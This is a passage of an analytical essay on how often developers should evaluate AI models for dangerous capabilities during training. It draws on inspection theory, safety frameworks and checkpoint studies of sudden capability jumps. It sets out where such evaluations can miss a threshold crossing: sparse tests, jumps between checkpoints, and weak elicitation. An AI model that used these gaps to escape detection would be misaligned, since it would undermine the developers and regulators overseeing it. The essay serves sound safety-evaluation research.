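These savings are probably an upper estimate for AI, because the planner in the study knew the law that governed the simulated crack growth, and nobody has an equally reliable law for dangerous abilities. *Optimal Adaptive Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Systems* (Bismut and Straub, 2021) also cites earlier work in which simple rules for single components performed almost as well as the best decision process. It recommends choosing a simple rule, such as inspecting when estimated reliability falls below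 a limit, and optimising it again after each new result. If the model of deterioration is right, optimising the rule again cannot raise the expected cost. A simple rule is also much easier to explain to a regulator than a table of decisions for thousands of possible beliefs.

### Cheap scores first, expensive tests later

A thorough evaluation every few days would be impractical, but a developer can run a cheap automated test on many checkpoints and save the thorough one for models that come near a warning level. If the cheap test costs 2% as much as the thorough one, using it daily during a 100-day training run costs as much as two thorough evaluations.

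METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones, uses this two-stage design. The developer starts with low-cost benchmarks and forecasts how much training compute would take a model past the warning scores. Once a model reaches any of these scores, the developer begins thorough evaluations. It repeats them for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated, and at least every six months. Before training a leading model further, the developer must also argue in writing that the next increase will not take the model past a dangerous threshold for which the developer lacks safeguards.

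The leading developers have similar arrangements. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* combines a growing set of automated evaluations with "deep dives" by experts, and Anthropic has a two-stage assessment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* sets an "alert threshold" on its early warning evaluations to flag models that may be approaching a critical level. An April 2026 update added Tracked Capability Levels (Google DeepMind, 2025), which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as a trigger for assessment before a model reaches a critical level.

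The safety margin is the distance between the warning level and the dangerous threshold. It has to cover how much the model may improve before the next test, including any improvement from training that continues while the developer waits for results. In the earlier example, a developer that tests every 14 days and gets results immediately needs a margin of about 27 points to keep the risk at 5%. The average rise accounts for 14 of these points and the noise for the other 13. If the results take another 14 days, the margin has to be about 47 points.

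A developer can also express the margin in effective compute. Suppose it tests at every fourfold increase, and compute grows another 1.5 times before the results arrive. The margin must then be at least sixfold, even without an allowance for noise. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, Google DeepMind's first framework had a safety buffer of this size, meant to keep models from reaching a critical level between evaluations.

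Close to the threshold, the calculated wait may be shorter than the time needed to prepare a test. The corrosion model in *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (Castro and Landesa, 2024) shortens the wait as the worst defect grows and as more defects appear, but never below a minimum preparation time. The owner replaces the system when the worst defect reaches a level somewhat below the failure threshold. A developer could similarly pause training or add safeguards once the required wait is shorter than a thorough evaluation takes.

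A dangerous ability may depend on several skills, each with its own score. *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (Yousefi and Coit, 2019) shows that the best inspection interval depends on how a system's parts combine. In a system that fails if any of its three parts fails, the best interval is 3.3 time units when all the parts are new and 0.14 when just one is close to failure. In a system that fails only if both of its parts fail, one part close to failure shortens the interval only from 5.23 to 4.63, but two shorten it to 0.15. So if any one skill would be enough to cause harm, the skill with the highest score relative to its threshold should set the date of the next test. One high score is less urgent if the model needs all the skills to cause harm.

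### Scores that come too late, and sudden jumps

Two-stage testing fails if the dangerous ability appears before the simple benchmark score reaches its warning level. The score only measures the ability indirectly, and the relationship between them may change. METR's template describes simple benchmarks as an approximate guide to dangerous abilities and recommends setting the warning levels low. It also requires thorough evaluations for any model specially trained on chemical or biological data, whatever its scores. That seems wise, because such training could improve a dangerous skill without much effect on general benchmarks. A developer should also occasionally run the thorough test on models below the warning level, to check that the score still reaches that level before the ability appears.

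The ability must also develop gradually enough to allow a warning, and experiments on training checkpoints give some evidence on whether it does. Reliability models can include both gradual wear and sudden shocks. In Yousefi and Coit's model, shocks arrive at random, and each one adds damage and may break a part immediately. But with the numbers in their example, a shock strong enough to break a part is practically impossible, so gradual wear determines the inspection intervals.

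Suppose instead that jumps past the threshold happen at a constant rate of j per day, whatever the last score was. The chance of no crossing within t days is then (1 − F(t))·e^(−jt). Even if the gradual risk F(t) is zero, keeping the total risk below Q requires

t ≤ −ln(1 − Q)/j

which is roughly Q/j when Q is small. With Q at 5% and a jump rate of 1% per day, the longest wait is about 5.1 days for any model, however low its score. The table adds jumps to the earlier example.

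| Distance to threshold | No jumps | Jumps at 0.2% per day | Jumps at 1% per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 points | 54 days | 26 days | 5.1 days |
| 40 points | 23 days | 19 days | 5.1 days |
| 10 points | 3.3 days | 3.2 days | 2.8 days |

Jumps make little difference near the threshold, where the risk from gradual change already requires frequent tests. When the score is far below the threshold, they almost entirely determine the interval, and a low score no longer reduces the number of tests by much. The jump rate is hard to estimate for the same reason that any hazard of a first crossing is, so a developer that waits 54 days because of a low score is implicitly assuming that the rate is below about 0.1% per day.

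The limit applies to whichever test would detect the jump. If a jump also raises the score on the cheap test, running that test frequently is enough, and the thorough evaluation can wait until the score reaches the warning level. If the cheap test doesn't detect the jump, the developer has to run the thorough evaluation at least every Q/j days, and the two-stage design saves much less money.

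## Experiments on how abilities appear during training

A test score gives early warning only if the ability rises slowly enough for a test to detect it partway. Researchers have measured such rises by testing many checkpoints from one training run, mostly on harmless tasks such as completing patterns or fixing software. Some abilities appeared within 1% of a run and others took much longer, and chance alone can change when an ability appears. Better elicitation can also reveal later that a model crossed a threshold at an earlier checkpoint than first measured, which inspection theory does not account for.

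### The dispute over sudden abilities

The question of how abilities appear first came up in comparisons between models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They wrote that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict such an ability. A dangerous ability might therefore also appear without warning.

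Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness came from harsh scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a measure such as exact match can jump while the model's probability for each correct token improves smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 50% to 95% over a training run. The chance of a fully correct answer stays below about 10% for the first two-thirds of the run, then climbs to 60% by the end.

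This would be fairly good news for a developer. A dangerous task may well require every step to be right, so a model could still cross the threshold late and quickly, but its score per token would have been rising throughout training.

Others doubted that smoother scores settle whether abilities appear suddenly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a 2024 reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, objects that some of these scores measure the wrong thing. One example is the Brier score, which measures squared error, so lower is better. On four-option questions where each option is correct equally often, a model that always gives the first option 100% averages 1.5, and a model that gives each option 25% gets 0.75. The second model scores much better, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting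 Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, still found jumps on two standard question sets when they used a continuous score based on probabilities.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. They trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add long numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that could handle longer numbers than those in training and one that could not, even under a continuous score. The share of successful models mostly rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains one model per size may therefore see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the seeds.

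### Why finished models cannot show the speed of a change

A test schedule depends on how fast an ability rises within a run, which these comparisons do not measure because each finished model contributes only one score, from the end of its training. If a model with 1 billion parameters fails a task and one with 4 billion succeeds, the larger model may have learned the task over half of its run or within an afternoon, and its final score would be the same. Smooth progress from size to size is also compatible with a jump inside every successful run, if the share of models that make the jump grows with size. Only a series of checkpoints from the same run can show how fast the ability rose.

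Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training and studied how much their predictions improve with more of the preceding text. Much of this ability seems to come from induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. In models with more than one layer, these heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The benefit of the extra text rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of prediction error, and then stayed level.

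For the large models, this window fell perhaps 1–2% of the way through the run, so it lasted about 1% of the run. This estimate is rough because Olsson and colleagues had only 15 snapshots of each large model.

### Jumps between neighbouring checkpoints

Pythia, an open collection of models with saved checkpoints, allows much finer measurements. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. Each run lasts 143,000 steps and has 154 checkpoints. After the first few, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or 0.7% of the run. The tasks were simple, such as repeating a string or continuing a numbered list. In the runs that Baherwani and colleagues examined closely, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped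 between two neighbouring checkpoints, so most of the rise took at most 0.7% of the run.

The probability of a single token is a smooth score, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain these jumps. The score gave no useful warning of the jumps when measured at this spacing.

A model's average score on a test with many questions can rise slowly even if its performance on each question jumps suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues found that these jumps happen at different times for different examples of the same task. If the jumps on 100 questions are spread over 20% of a training run, the average score climbs over that whole 20%. A broad test therefore gives more warning than a few similar questions, unless the harm depends on one of the skills the model learns first.

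### Software repair and combined skills

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest to studying a worrying ability. It tested nine checkpoints from across the five stages of pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter model. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that the model has to fix by running commands and editing files. The tasks are harmless, but an attacker could use many of the same skills.

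The model solved 10% of the problems at the end of the second stage. The third stage introduced longer texts and data resembling records of agents at work. The success rate reached 23% two-thirds of the way through that stage and 27% at its end, but only 31% by the end of the fifth. More than 60% of the gain after the second stage therefore came in the first two-thirds of the third.

The developer effectively set the date of this rise by changing the training material. Tests scheduled only by time or compute could easily be badly timed to detect it, which is another reason to test soon after any change in the training material.

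Over the last third of the third stage, the software score rose by 4.35 points but the average of the general benchmarks rose by only 0.09, so those benchmarks would have been a poor trigger for a thorough evaluation. The share of valid tool calls was a better indicator. It rose from 80% to 97% during the second stage, before the model could solve many of the problems.

Component skills could serve as a warning more generally. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens of training. Over a full trillion tokens, the checkpoints are about 50 billion tokens apart, so a rise that took less than 5% of the period would look like a single step. The study therefore shows when skills appeared and in what order, but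 not how long each rise took. The order was fairly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models.

Some of the tasks combine simpler ones, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than its parts. It appeared before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. A developer that waited for every part to appear before testing the combination would have been too late in more than a quarter of the cases. The 54 include any cases in which the combination and a part appeared at the same checkpoint, so the developer may have had no warning in some of those either.

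### Long plateaus in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can leave an ability near zero for most of a run. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to write programs for a puzzle game about sorting robots. Before training, the model could not solve the chosen type of puzzle in 128 attempts. The researchers first rewarded it for each check its program passed, and later only for complete solutions, which had to pass every check. For about 450 steps after this switch, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Then it suddenly found the right strategy and went on to solve nearly all of them.

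Each training step includes 768 scored attempts, so this record is almost continuous and the flat stretch is not a gap between tests. On a second task, simulating bouncing balls, the same model stayed near zero, then jumped to about 70% around step 200 of 300. Afterwards, it could solve 60–70% of problems in some combinations it had never trained on, up from almost none. An ability that nobody set out to teach could cross a threshold in the same way.

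On the first puzzle, the graded score (the share of checks passed) rose hundreds of steps before the jump. This gave some warning but did not indicate when the jump would come. On a harder type of puzzle, the graded score also rose a little, but no jump followed. A developer that reacted to every such rise would therefore sometimes raise a false alarm.

The choice of training tasks may determine how abruptly a model progresses. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, a 2026 paper that combines theory and experiments, finds that a model progresses smoothly if the tasks range evenly from easy to hard, because each level prepares it for the next. Large gaps in difficulty lead to plateaus and sudden transitions. A developer knows its own mix of tasks, so it could plan more frequent tests for a run with such gaps.

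A model can also lose an ability it gained earlier in training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, another 2026 paper, tracks problems that a model could not solve in 256 attempts before reinforcement learning. Some became solvable by the second pass through the training data but were unsolvable again by the twentieth. The inspection models rule this out by assumption. If a dangerous ability came and went like this, a test at the end of the run could find nothing, but anyone with the earlier checkpoint could still use the ability.

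### What the widths mean for a schedule

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Measurements | Task | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Various | 15 snapshots of each large model | Using earlier text | About 1% of a large run |
| Baherwani and colleagues | 14–410 million | 154 checkpoints, mostly 0.7% of the run apart | Simple patterns | At most 0.7% of the run |
| Liu and colleagues | 410 million–13 billion | About 20 checkpoints, up to 50 billion tokens apart | 91 simple tasks | Dates only |
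| Qin and colleagues | 30 billion | 9 checkpoints in five stages | Software repair | Mostly within two-thirds of one stage |
| Sun and colleagues | 4 billion | Every training step | Robot puzzles | Sudden, after about 450 flat steps |
| Sun and colleagues | 4 billion | Every training step | Bouncing balls | Sudden, near step 200 of 300 |

Suppose a rise takes up a share w of the training run, tests are a share s apart, and the rise is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests. The chance that at least one test lands within the rise is w/s, or 100% if w is larger than s. With tests every 10% of the run, a test lands within a 2% rise 20% of the time and within a 0.7% rise only 7% of the time. If no test lands within the rise, the score is at its old level at one test and at its new level at the next, so the developer learns of the crossing only after it has happened. To be sure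 of a test within the rise, the developer would need about 50 tests for the 2% rise and 143 for the 0.7% rise.

These odds overstate the chance of a warning, because a test gives warning only if it comes before the score reaches the threshold and its result also arrives by then. If the score rises steadily and the threshold is halfway up, only the first half of the rise is useful for testing. The wait for results shortens that period further. In a 100-day run with tests every 10 days, at least one test always falls within a 20-day climb to the threshold. But if results take 14 days, only a test in the first 6 days of the climb can give warning, and the chance of one is 60%. With the same delay, a two-day climb leaves no chance of warning, however often the developer tests.

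Thorough evaluations every 0.7% of a training run are not feasible, but automated ones may be. At 2% of the price each, 143 automated tests would cost about as much as three thorough evaluations. That would be reasonable if the automated test measured the right ability and gave its result within hours.

Saved checkpoints also help a developer that discovers a crossing late. Baherwani and colleagues used a binary search to find a jump among 154 checkpoints. This method repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining range, so it needs only about eight tests here. A developer could search the checkpoints saved since its last clean test in the same way, then review only the work the model did after the crossing, instead of everything since that test. The method fails if the ability comes and goes.

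Nobody knows how far these widths apply to dangerous abilities. There seems to be no comparable published series for weapons knowledge or cyberattacks, and most of the models studied are tiny by current standards. Baherwani and colleagues do not settle whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities. A complex task probably depends on many skills, and performance on it may rise more slowly than on a single pattern, as it did for software repair. But performance could also stay low until the model learns one missing skill, then jump. A developer therefore should not rely on a slow rise until it has measured one for the ability in question.

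### Why the dates vary

The hazard in these experiments rises and falls over a run. It is concentrated near the start for induction heads and peaks after a change in the data for software repair. For the simple Pythia tasks, the timing depends heavily on the random seed. Models of the same size learned the same task at very different points in training, and some of the smallest never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average, so failing to find an ability in a small trial run could falsely reassure evaluators about a larger one.

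The ten seeds are the closest thing here to a batch of generators, so they allow a direct estimate of the survival probability. A developer could do the same for small models but is unlikely to train its largest model ten times.

Training choices also affect when abilities appear. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found, in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, that the time until an induction head forms in a simplified model grows with the square of the input text's length, so doubling the length makes the time about four times as long. Sun and colleagues compared two sets of preparatory puzzles of similar difficulty. The model almost completely mastered the target puzzle after training on one set but scored low after training on the other.

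*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, a 2026 study of grammar in models with 35 to 130 million parameters, found that accuracy rose earlier on test sentences whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training data than on those whose phrase did not. A test that overlaps with the training data can therefore make a model seem to cross a threshold earlier than it does, at least if the threshold concerns new problems.

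Finally, the date depends on the scoring rule. Liu and colleagues found a stable order only when they used a fixed accuracy as the threshold. When they used a fraction of each model's own best score, agreement between models fell substantially. The number of attempts can matter just as much. In one of Qin and colleagues' comparisons, an open model with 30 billion parameters solved 7% of the software problems in a single attempt and 24% at least once in eight attempts, but it solved none of them all eight times. It therefore crosses a 20% threshold only if one success in eight attempts is enough. That rule is the more realistic one for an attacker who can try repeatedly and check the results.

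### When better elicitation moves the date

Even with a fixed scoring rule, a checkpoint's score depends on how hard the testers try. Qin and colleagues gave a model with 35 billion parameters the same 100 software problems in several text formats. It solved 4% in JSON, a rigid format, and 33% in a looser one. A developer that tested the model only in JSON could have declared it far below a threshold it had already passed.

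Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, can have a similar effect. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on exam questions and school mathematics. After fine-tuning, weaker checkpoints began to do better than chance, and fine-tuning on more examples extended this to even weaker ones.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, instead applied reinforcement learning to early checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 50 billion tokens. The checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, 8% of the way through pretraining, solved about 2% of a set of school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. With a detection threshold of 15%, a test without reinforcement learning would have missed this ability. The method was unreliable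 this early, because runs with some random seeds did not improve at all. The 18% figure excludes those runs.

This training may create a new ability instead of revealing an old one. Sun and colleagues' puzzles support that reading, because the original model failed in all 128 attempts and the trained one solved nearly everything. For safety, though, this distinction matters less than who could do the training. Someone who stole the parameters could, so the developer should count what a checkpoint can do after further training. For misuse by customers who can only send prompts, a fairer test is to give the model good prompts and tools without training it further.

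Later elicitation can therefore change the failure date, which all the schedules so far treat as fixed. For example, a developer might test on days 60 and 80 and first find a crossing on day 80. A year later, better tools show that the day-50 checkpoint was already above the threshold. The day-60 test now counts as a miss, and the measured delay grows from at most 20 days to at least 30. For stolen parameters, the relevant failure date is the one found with later methods, because a thief can wait for them.

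A developer can allow for some of this by estimating what further training would add. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chess-playing models of up to 1 billion parameters. A model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts its training text, was a good predictor of how well it would play after a given amount of reinforcement learning. They found the same pattern in a mathematics model.

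Snell and colleagues forecast when an ability will appear by fine-tuning weak checkpoints on different amounts of data and extrapolating to the point where a model would succeed from a few examples in its prompt. In some cases, the method predicted the rise using models trained with a quarter of the compute at which it occurred. In a 100-day run that uses compute at a steady rate, that would give a developer a warning on day 25 of a rise on day 100, even if the model's score without fine-tuning was still at chance. However, they checked the method mainly on tasks that stronger models could already do, and a developer can't check it this way for a threshold that no model has crossed.

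## Models and field data on the timing of AI evaluations

Very few studies model the timing of AI evaluations directly. One theoretical study shows how gaps in a set of tests delay the detection of a crossing, no matter how often the developer runs the tests. Another study derives an interval very similar to the one given by the square-root rule and estimates one of its inputs from 2,611 job interviews conducted by an AI agent. That agent was already in use, so a developer would have to adapt the results somewhat before applying them to training.

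### Gaps in the tests

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, places all dangers on a single scale from mild to severe. Each test targets one level, and a test aimed above the model's true level never succeeds. The testers report the highest level at which any test succeeds. The reported level may be too low, but by assumption it is never too high.

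The test sensitivity, r(y), describes how well the tests cover level y. One can think of it as the number of working tests per unit of the scale. Let R be the total sensitivity between level y and the model's true level, which is the integral of r over that range. The chance that the testers find nothing above y is then

F(y) = exp(−R)

This has the same form as the survival probability, with sensitivity in place of the hazard rate and levels of danger in place of time.

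Suppose the threshold is at level 5, a model has reached level 7, and the sensitivity is 0.5 per level. R is then 2 × 0.5 = 1, so there is a 37% chance that no test shows the model to be above the threshold. If the sensitivity were four times as high, the chance would be less than 2%. With a constant sensitivity r, the reported level is on average about 1/r below the true level, which is two levels in the first case and half a level in the second.

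Bova and colleagues simulate a true danger level that rises by one per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. The sensitivities in the table reproduce their results.

| Sensitivity per level | Crossings never detected | Average lag when detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | Almost none | 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 throughout | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| 2, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
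| 0.5, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | 40% | 1.27 steps |

The average lag can mislead. The last row has worse tests than the second but a shorter average lag, because many crossings that good tests would have caught late go undetected and are left out of the average. If the threshold lies above the level where testing drops off, the tests miss more than 80% of crossings.

The simulated testers evaluate at every step, so the results do not directly show how the spacing of tests affects detection. If danger rises by one level per month and the sensitivity is 0.5 per level everywhere above the threshold, the AI model takes an average of two months to climb the two levels between the threshold and a test that works. The crossing then stays hidden until the next evaluation, which is half an interval away on average. Switching from monthly to fortnightly evaluations would cut the average delay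 only from about 2.5 months to 2.25, while doubling the sensitivity and keeping the monthly schedule would cut it to 1.5.

This comparison depends on Bova and colleagues' simplifying assumption that a test that has missed a danger will keep missing it as the model improves. Under this assumption, more frequent testing cannot fix the misses.

Bova and colleagues recommend that a developer with a limited budget divide it between tests for dangers near the current estimate and tests for the threshold. In the model, if the developer builds only the first kind, its estimate falls further and further behind the actual danger. A developer that tests only for the threshold cannot see the trend leading up to it and may be unprepared when it is crossed.

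Another simulation assumes that competition makes developers cut their spending on new tests. The early spending at first brings the reported level closer to the true one. Then the early tests run out, and a large gap opens just past the threshold. A developer in this position would have a good record of tracking danger until it mattered most. The decline in spending is an input to the simulation, so this result is not evidence that competition reduces spending.

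Bova and colleagues do not fit their model to any data. Real evaluations usually produce pass rates on families of tasks, which are hard to convert into a sensitivity at each level of danger. They can also give false positives, which the model rules out. The percentages in the table are therefore only illustrative.

### An interval for a system that drifts

Zhang and Esposito start from a different problem, in which a firm is using an AI agent whose reliability can rise or fall unnoticed. The firm's last evaluation gradually becomes a worse guide to the agent's current performance, and there is no single failure to detect.

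Let q be the variance that drift adds per week. If an evaluation measures reliability almost exactly, the variance of the firm's estimate s weeks later is qs. Acting on a wrong estimate causes losses, for example when engineers work on the wrong problem. Zhang and Esposito assume a loss of κ per week for each unit of variance and call κ the loss weight.

If the firm evaluates the agent every h weeks, the variance averages qh/2 over an interval. With a cost of c for each batch of evaluations, the total cost per week is

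c/h + κqh/2

Setting the derivative, −c/h² + κq/2, to zero gives

h = √(2c/(κq))

The square-root rule for hidden failures comes from almost the same expression. Its expected cost per day before the failure is c1/T + λc2·T/2, so κq has replaced λc2. Both products measure how quickly the expected cost of not inspecting rises. It rises in the original rule because a failure becomes more likely as time passes, and here because the latest evaluation becomes less accurate.

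The drift formula therefore tolerates errors in its inputs just as well. It assumes that each batch's measurement noise is small compared with the drift over one interval. If the batches are noisy, the best interval is somewhat shorter than the formula gives, because errors in successive batches partly average out.

### How fast one agent changed

The agent in the study, Zara, interviews job candidates by video for micro1, a firm that recruits people for AI training and other remote work. From March to August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks. Their checklist covered nine areas, such as response delays and conversation structure, and Zhang and Esposito combined the results into one index.

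Scores depended more on the reviewer than on the date. A reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the original reviewer. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for this difference, the index showed a rise of 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. Without the adjustment, the agent would have appeared not to improve, because the raw average hardly changed. They could make the adjustment only because both reviewers had scored part of each later batch.

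The same problem could easily arise in training. If a developer changes its grading model or its elicitation between two checkpoints, the scores may change even if ability does not. Running the new setup on an older checkpoint would separate the effect of the setup from any change in ability, but would require one more evaluation.

Zhang and Esposito estimated how long an evaluation stays useful by excluding the score changes around the three dates when the firm updated the agent. The remaining drift had a standard deviation of 0.086 in a typical week. At that rate, the uncertainty reaches 0.20 standard deviations after about five weeks, which matches the largest change around an update. After that long without an evaluation, a firm could no longer tell whether such a change had happened.

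The five-week figure is very imprecise, with a 95% range from 1 to 21 weeks. It is also based on the assumption that drift is gradual, although the index moved in a few steps. The largest was a jump of 0.34 standard deviations in late May, seven weeks after the previous update. When Zhang and Esposito excluded that period too, the estimated drift fell to zero. The firm's records don't show what caused the jump. Someone may have made an unrecorded change, the supplier of the underlying AI model may have altered it without changing its name, or the mix of candidates may have shifted.

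A simple calculation shows how much depends on this one event. Outside the update periods, the data cover about 16 weeks. A single jump of 0.34 in 16 weeks adds a variance of 0.34²/16, or about 0.0072 per week, and the fitted value is 0.086², or about 0.0074. If such jumps arrive at random, one in 16 weeks is compatible with anything from one every three weeks to one every twelve years. (*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) likewise describes evidence about AI systems as losing its value at different rates, often in jumps.)

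Zhang and Esposito do not calculate the best interval, because they know neither the cost of a batch nor the loss weight. But the two terms in the formula are equal at the optimum, which allows a rough check of the firm's fortnightly schedule. The firm paid its reviewers $7,806 a month, or about $1,800 a week, so the schedule was about right if relying on outdated scores cost the firm the same amount. If outdated scores cost only a quarter of that, evaluating every four weeks would have been better.

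Liu Zhang and Mark Esposito both have ties to micro1. Esposito is the firm's chief economist, according to its page for *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and micro1's chief executive are also co-authors of that paper, which argues that demand for human evaluation work will persist even as AI models improve, because the value of earlier work fades. micro1 also sells a managed evaluation service that uses human evaluators, so a finding that evaluations go out of date within weeks suits its business. But Zhang and Esposito report the wide range around their estimate and say they cannot tell from their data whether the evaluations improved the agent. The conflict of interest is a reason to replicate the study at another firm, but the small number of jumps is a bigger problem.

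### Why an evaluation needs a possible response

The formula for h assumes that the firm will use what it learns. Zhang and Esposito prove that an evaluation is otherwise worth nothing to the firm. If the firm cannot repair the agent, or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, evaluation changes neither the agent's reliability over time nor the losses from failures, so it only adds its own cost.

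The value does not keep rising with the ability to respond. In one of their examples, an agent has two equally likely faults, exactly one of which is real. The real fault would cause a loss of 10, and each repair costs 1.

| Repairs the firm can make | Expected gain without evaluation | Expected gain with evaluation | Value of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

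An evaluation helps a firm most when the firm can make only one repair, because it needs to know which fault is real. If it can make two, it could fix both possible faults without checking, so an evaluation only saves it an unnecessary repair.

A developer that applies its strictest safeguards to every model is in a similar position to the firm with two repairs, since it can learn from testing only where it could relax them. A developer that would release the model on a fixed date with fixed safeguards is in the position of the firm with no repairs. Its evaluations could still be valuable, because the proof covers only the firm's own losses from this agent. A regulator or a customer might act on a result that the developer ignores, and the developer might use the result to plan its next model.

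A result must also arrive before the decision it could change. At micro1, the reviewers produced findings roughly every two weeks, but the firm changed the production version of the agent only three times in five months, so weeks passed between many findings and the next update. About 63% of recorded groups of code changes came within a week of new findings, compared with 67% expected by chance. This is weak evidence that the findings had no influence, because the test would often miss a real link.

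This suggests scheduling evaluations around decisions as well as at regular intervals. In a training run, the decisions might include starting reinforcement learning, giving staff access to the model and releasing it. Each evaluation should begin early enough for its result to affect the decision. Evaluations between these dates are worthwhile only if a bad result would lead to an unscheduled response, such as a pause, as it presumably should for a dangerous capability.

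The firm also scored versions of the agent that it had not yet released. Reviewers' average score for their overall impression of these versions began to fall in mid-May, from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9 in the worst weeks. Engineers' experiments with reconnecting dropped calls in June may explain part of the decline, but the decline began about three weeks before their first recorded change. The problem never reached the production version, although there is no record of whether the evaluations were the reason. Scores for the nine checklist areas barely changed, so a firm that tracked only those would probably have missed the problem, however often it evaluated the agent.

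### From a deployed agent to a training run

Zara could get better or worse between evaluations, whereas training mostly improves an AI's abilities. A steady rise does not by itself make an evaluation outdated. If a score rises by 5 points every week, the developer can take the last result and add 5 points for each week since. Only departures from the trend count towards q.

The difficulty is that the developer may not know the trend, especially after a change in training. Suppose that the weekly rise itself has a variance of v. The uncertainty after s weeks is then vs², which grows much faster than qs. Its average over an interval is vh²/3, and repeating the derivation gives

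h = ∛(3c/(2κv))

With this cube-root rule, the best interval depends less on the cost of an evaluation than it does with a square-root rule. If the cost falls to a quarter, the interval falls to 63% of its previous length instead of half.

The loss weight is harder to carry over. Zhang and Esposito treat overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, which is reasonable for an interviewing agent. For a dangerous ability, an underestimate is usually far worse, and it matters mainly near the threshold. An error of 5 points is harmless if a model is 80 points below the threshold, but it could hide a crossing if the model is 3 points below. κ should therefore rise as the model approaches the threshold, shortening the interval, which a condition-based rule does automatically.

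Their method of estimating drift is easier to reuse. A developer could score a series of neighbouring checkpoints with a cheap test, subtract the variance that comes from measurement noise, and estimate q and v for its own run. Jumps would cause the same problem here, and experiments on training checkpoints have also found them. Zhang and Esposito recommend evaluating the agent after every known update and using the interval only for changes that the firm can't explain from its records. This agrees with the earlier advice to test soon after any change in training.

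### Checks within a single task

Studies of individual tasks cover much shorter periods, but they include some theory and a direct comparison between fixed and adaptive inspection. *The Critical Horizon* considers a long chain of steps in which an early step may be wrong, and assumes that evidence about that step fades as later steps follow. If the evidence fades at a constant rate, evenly spaced checks give the best worst-case result. Otherwise, each check should come as late as possible before the evidence becomes too weak, which puts the checks closest together where the evidence fades fastest. The method traces an error to its source. A developer might use it to work out which stage of training produced an ability, but it does not determine how soon to test for one.

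*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared inspection schedules for a coding agent on 300 real software problems. A second AI model first inspected the agent's work after five steps. If the work was on track or had only minor problems, the wait before the next inspection grew by two steps, up to 20. If the agent was badly off course, the inspecting model made it redo the latest step and the wait went back to five.

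| Schedule | Problems solved | Inspections per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 42.3% | 5.9 | 1.03 million |
| Every 3 steps | 45.7% | 12.5 | 1.18 million |
| Every 5 steps | 42.0% | 8.0 | 1.20 million |
| Every 7 steps | 33.3% | 5.1 | 1.03 million |

The adaptive schedule did about as well as inspecting every five steps, with roughly a quarter fewer inspections. Inspecting every three steps led to slightly more solved problems, but the difference was not statistically significant. The adaptive schedule clearly outperformed inspecting every seven steps while using a similar number of tokens.

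The size of this advantage may depend on the agent. Wang and colleagues ran the full comparison on only one of their two agents. In a separate test with a simpler form of inspection, the other agent solved between 31% and 33% of the problems at all three fixed intervals, so the spacing hardly mattered there. The inspections also included advice to the agent, so their timing affected how well the agent worked as well as how soon errors were found. Capability evaluations normally don't change the model being trained, so they would not have this benefit.

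## Published evaluation schedules compared with the calculated ones

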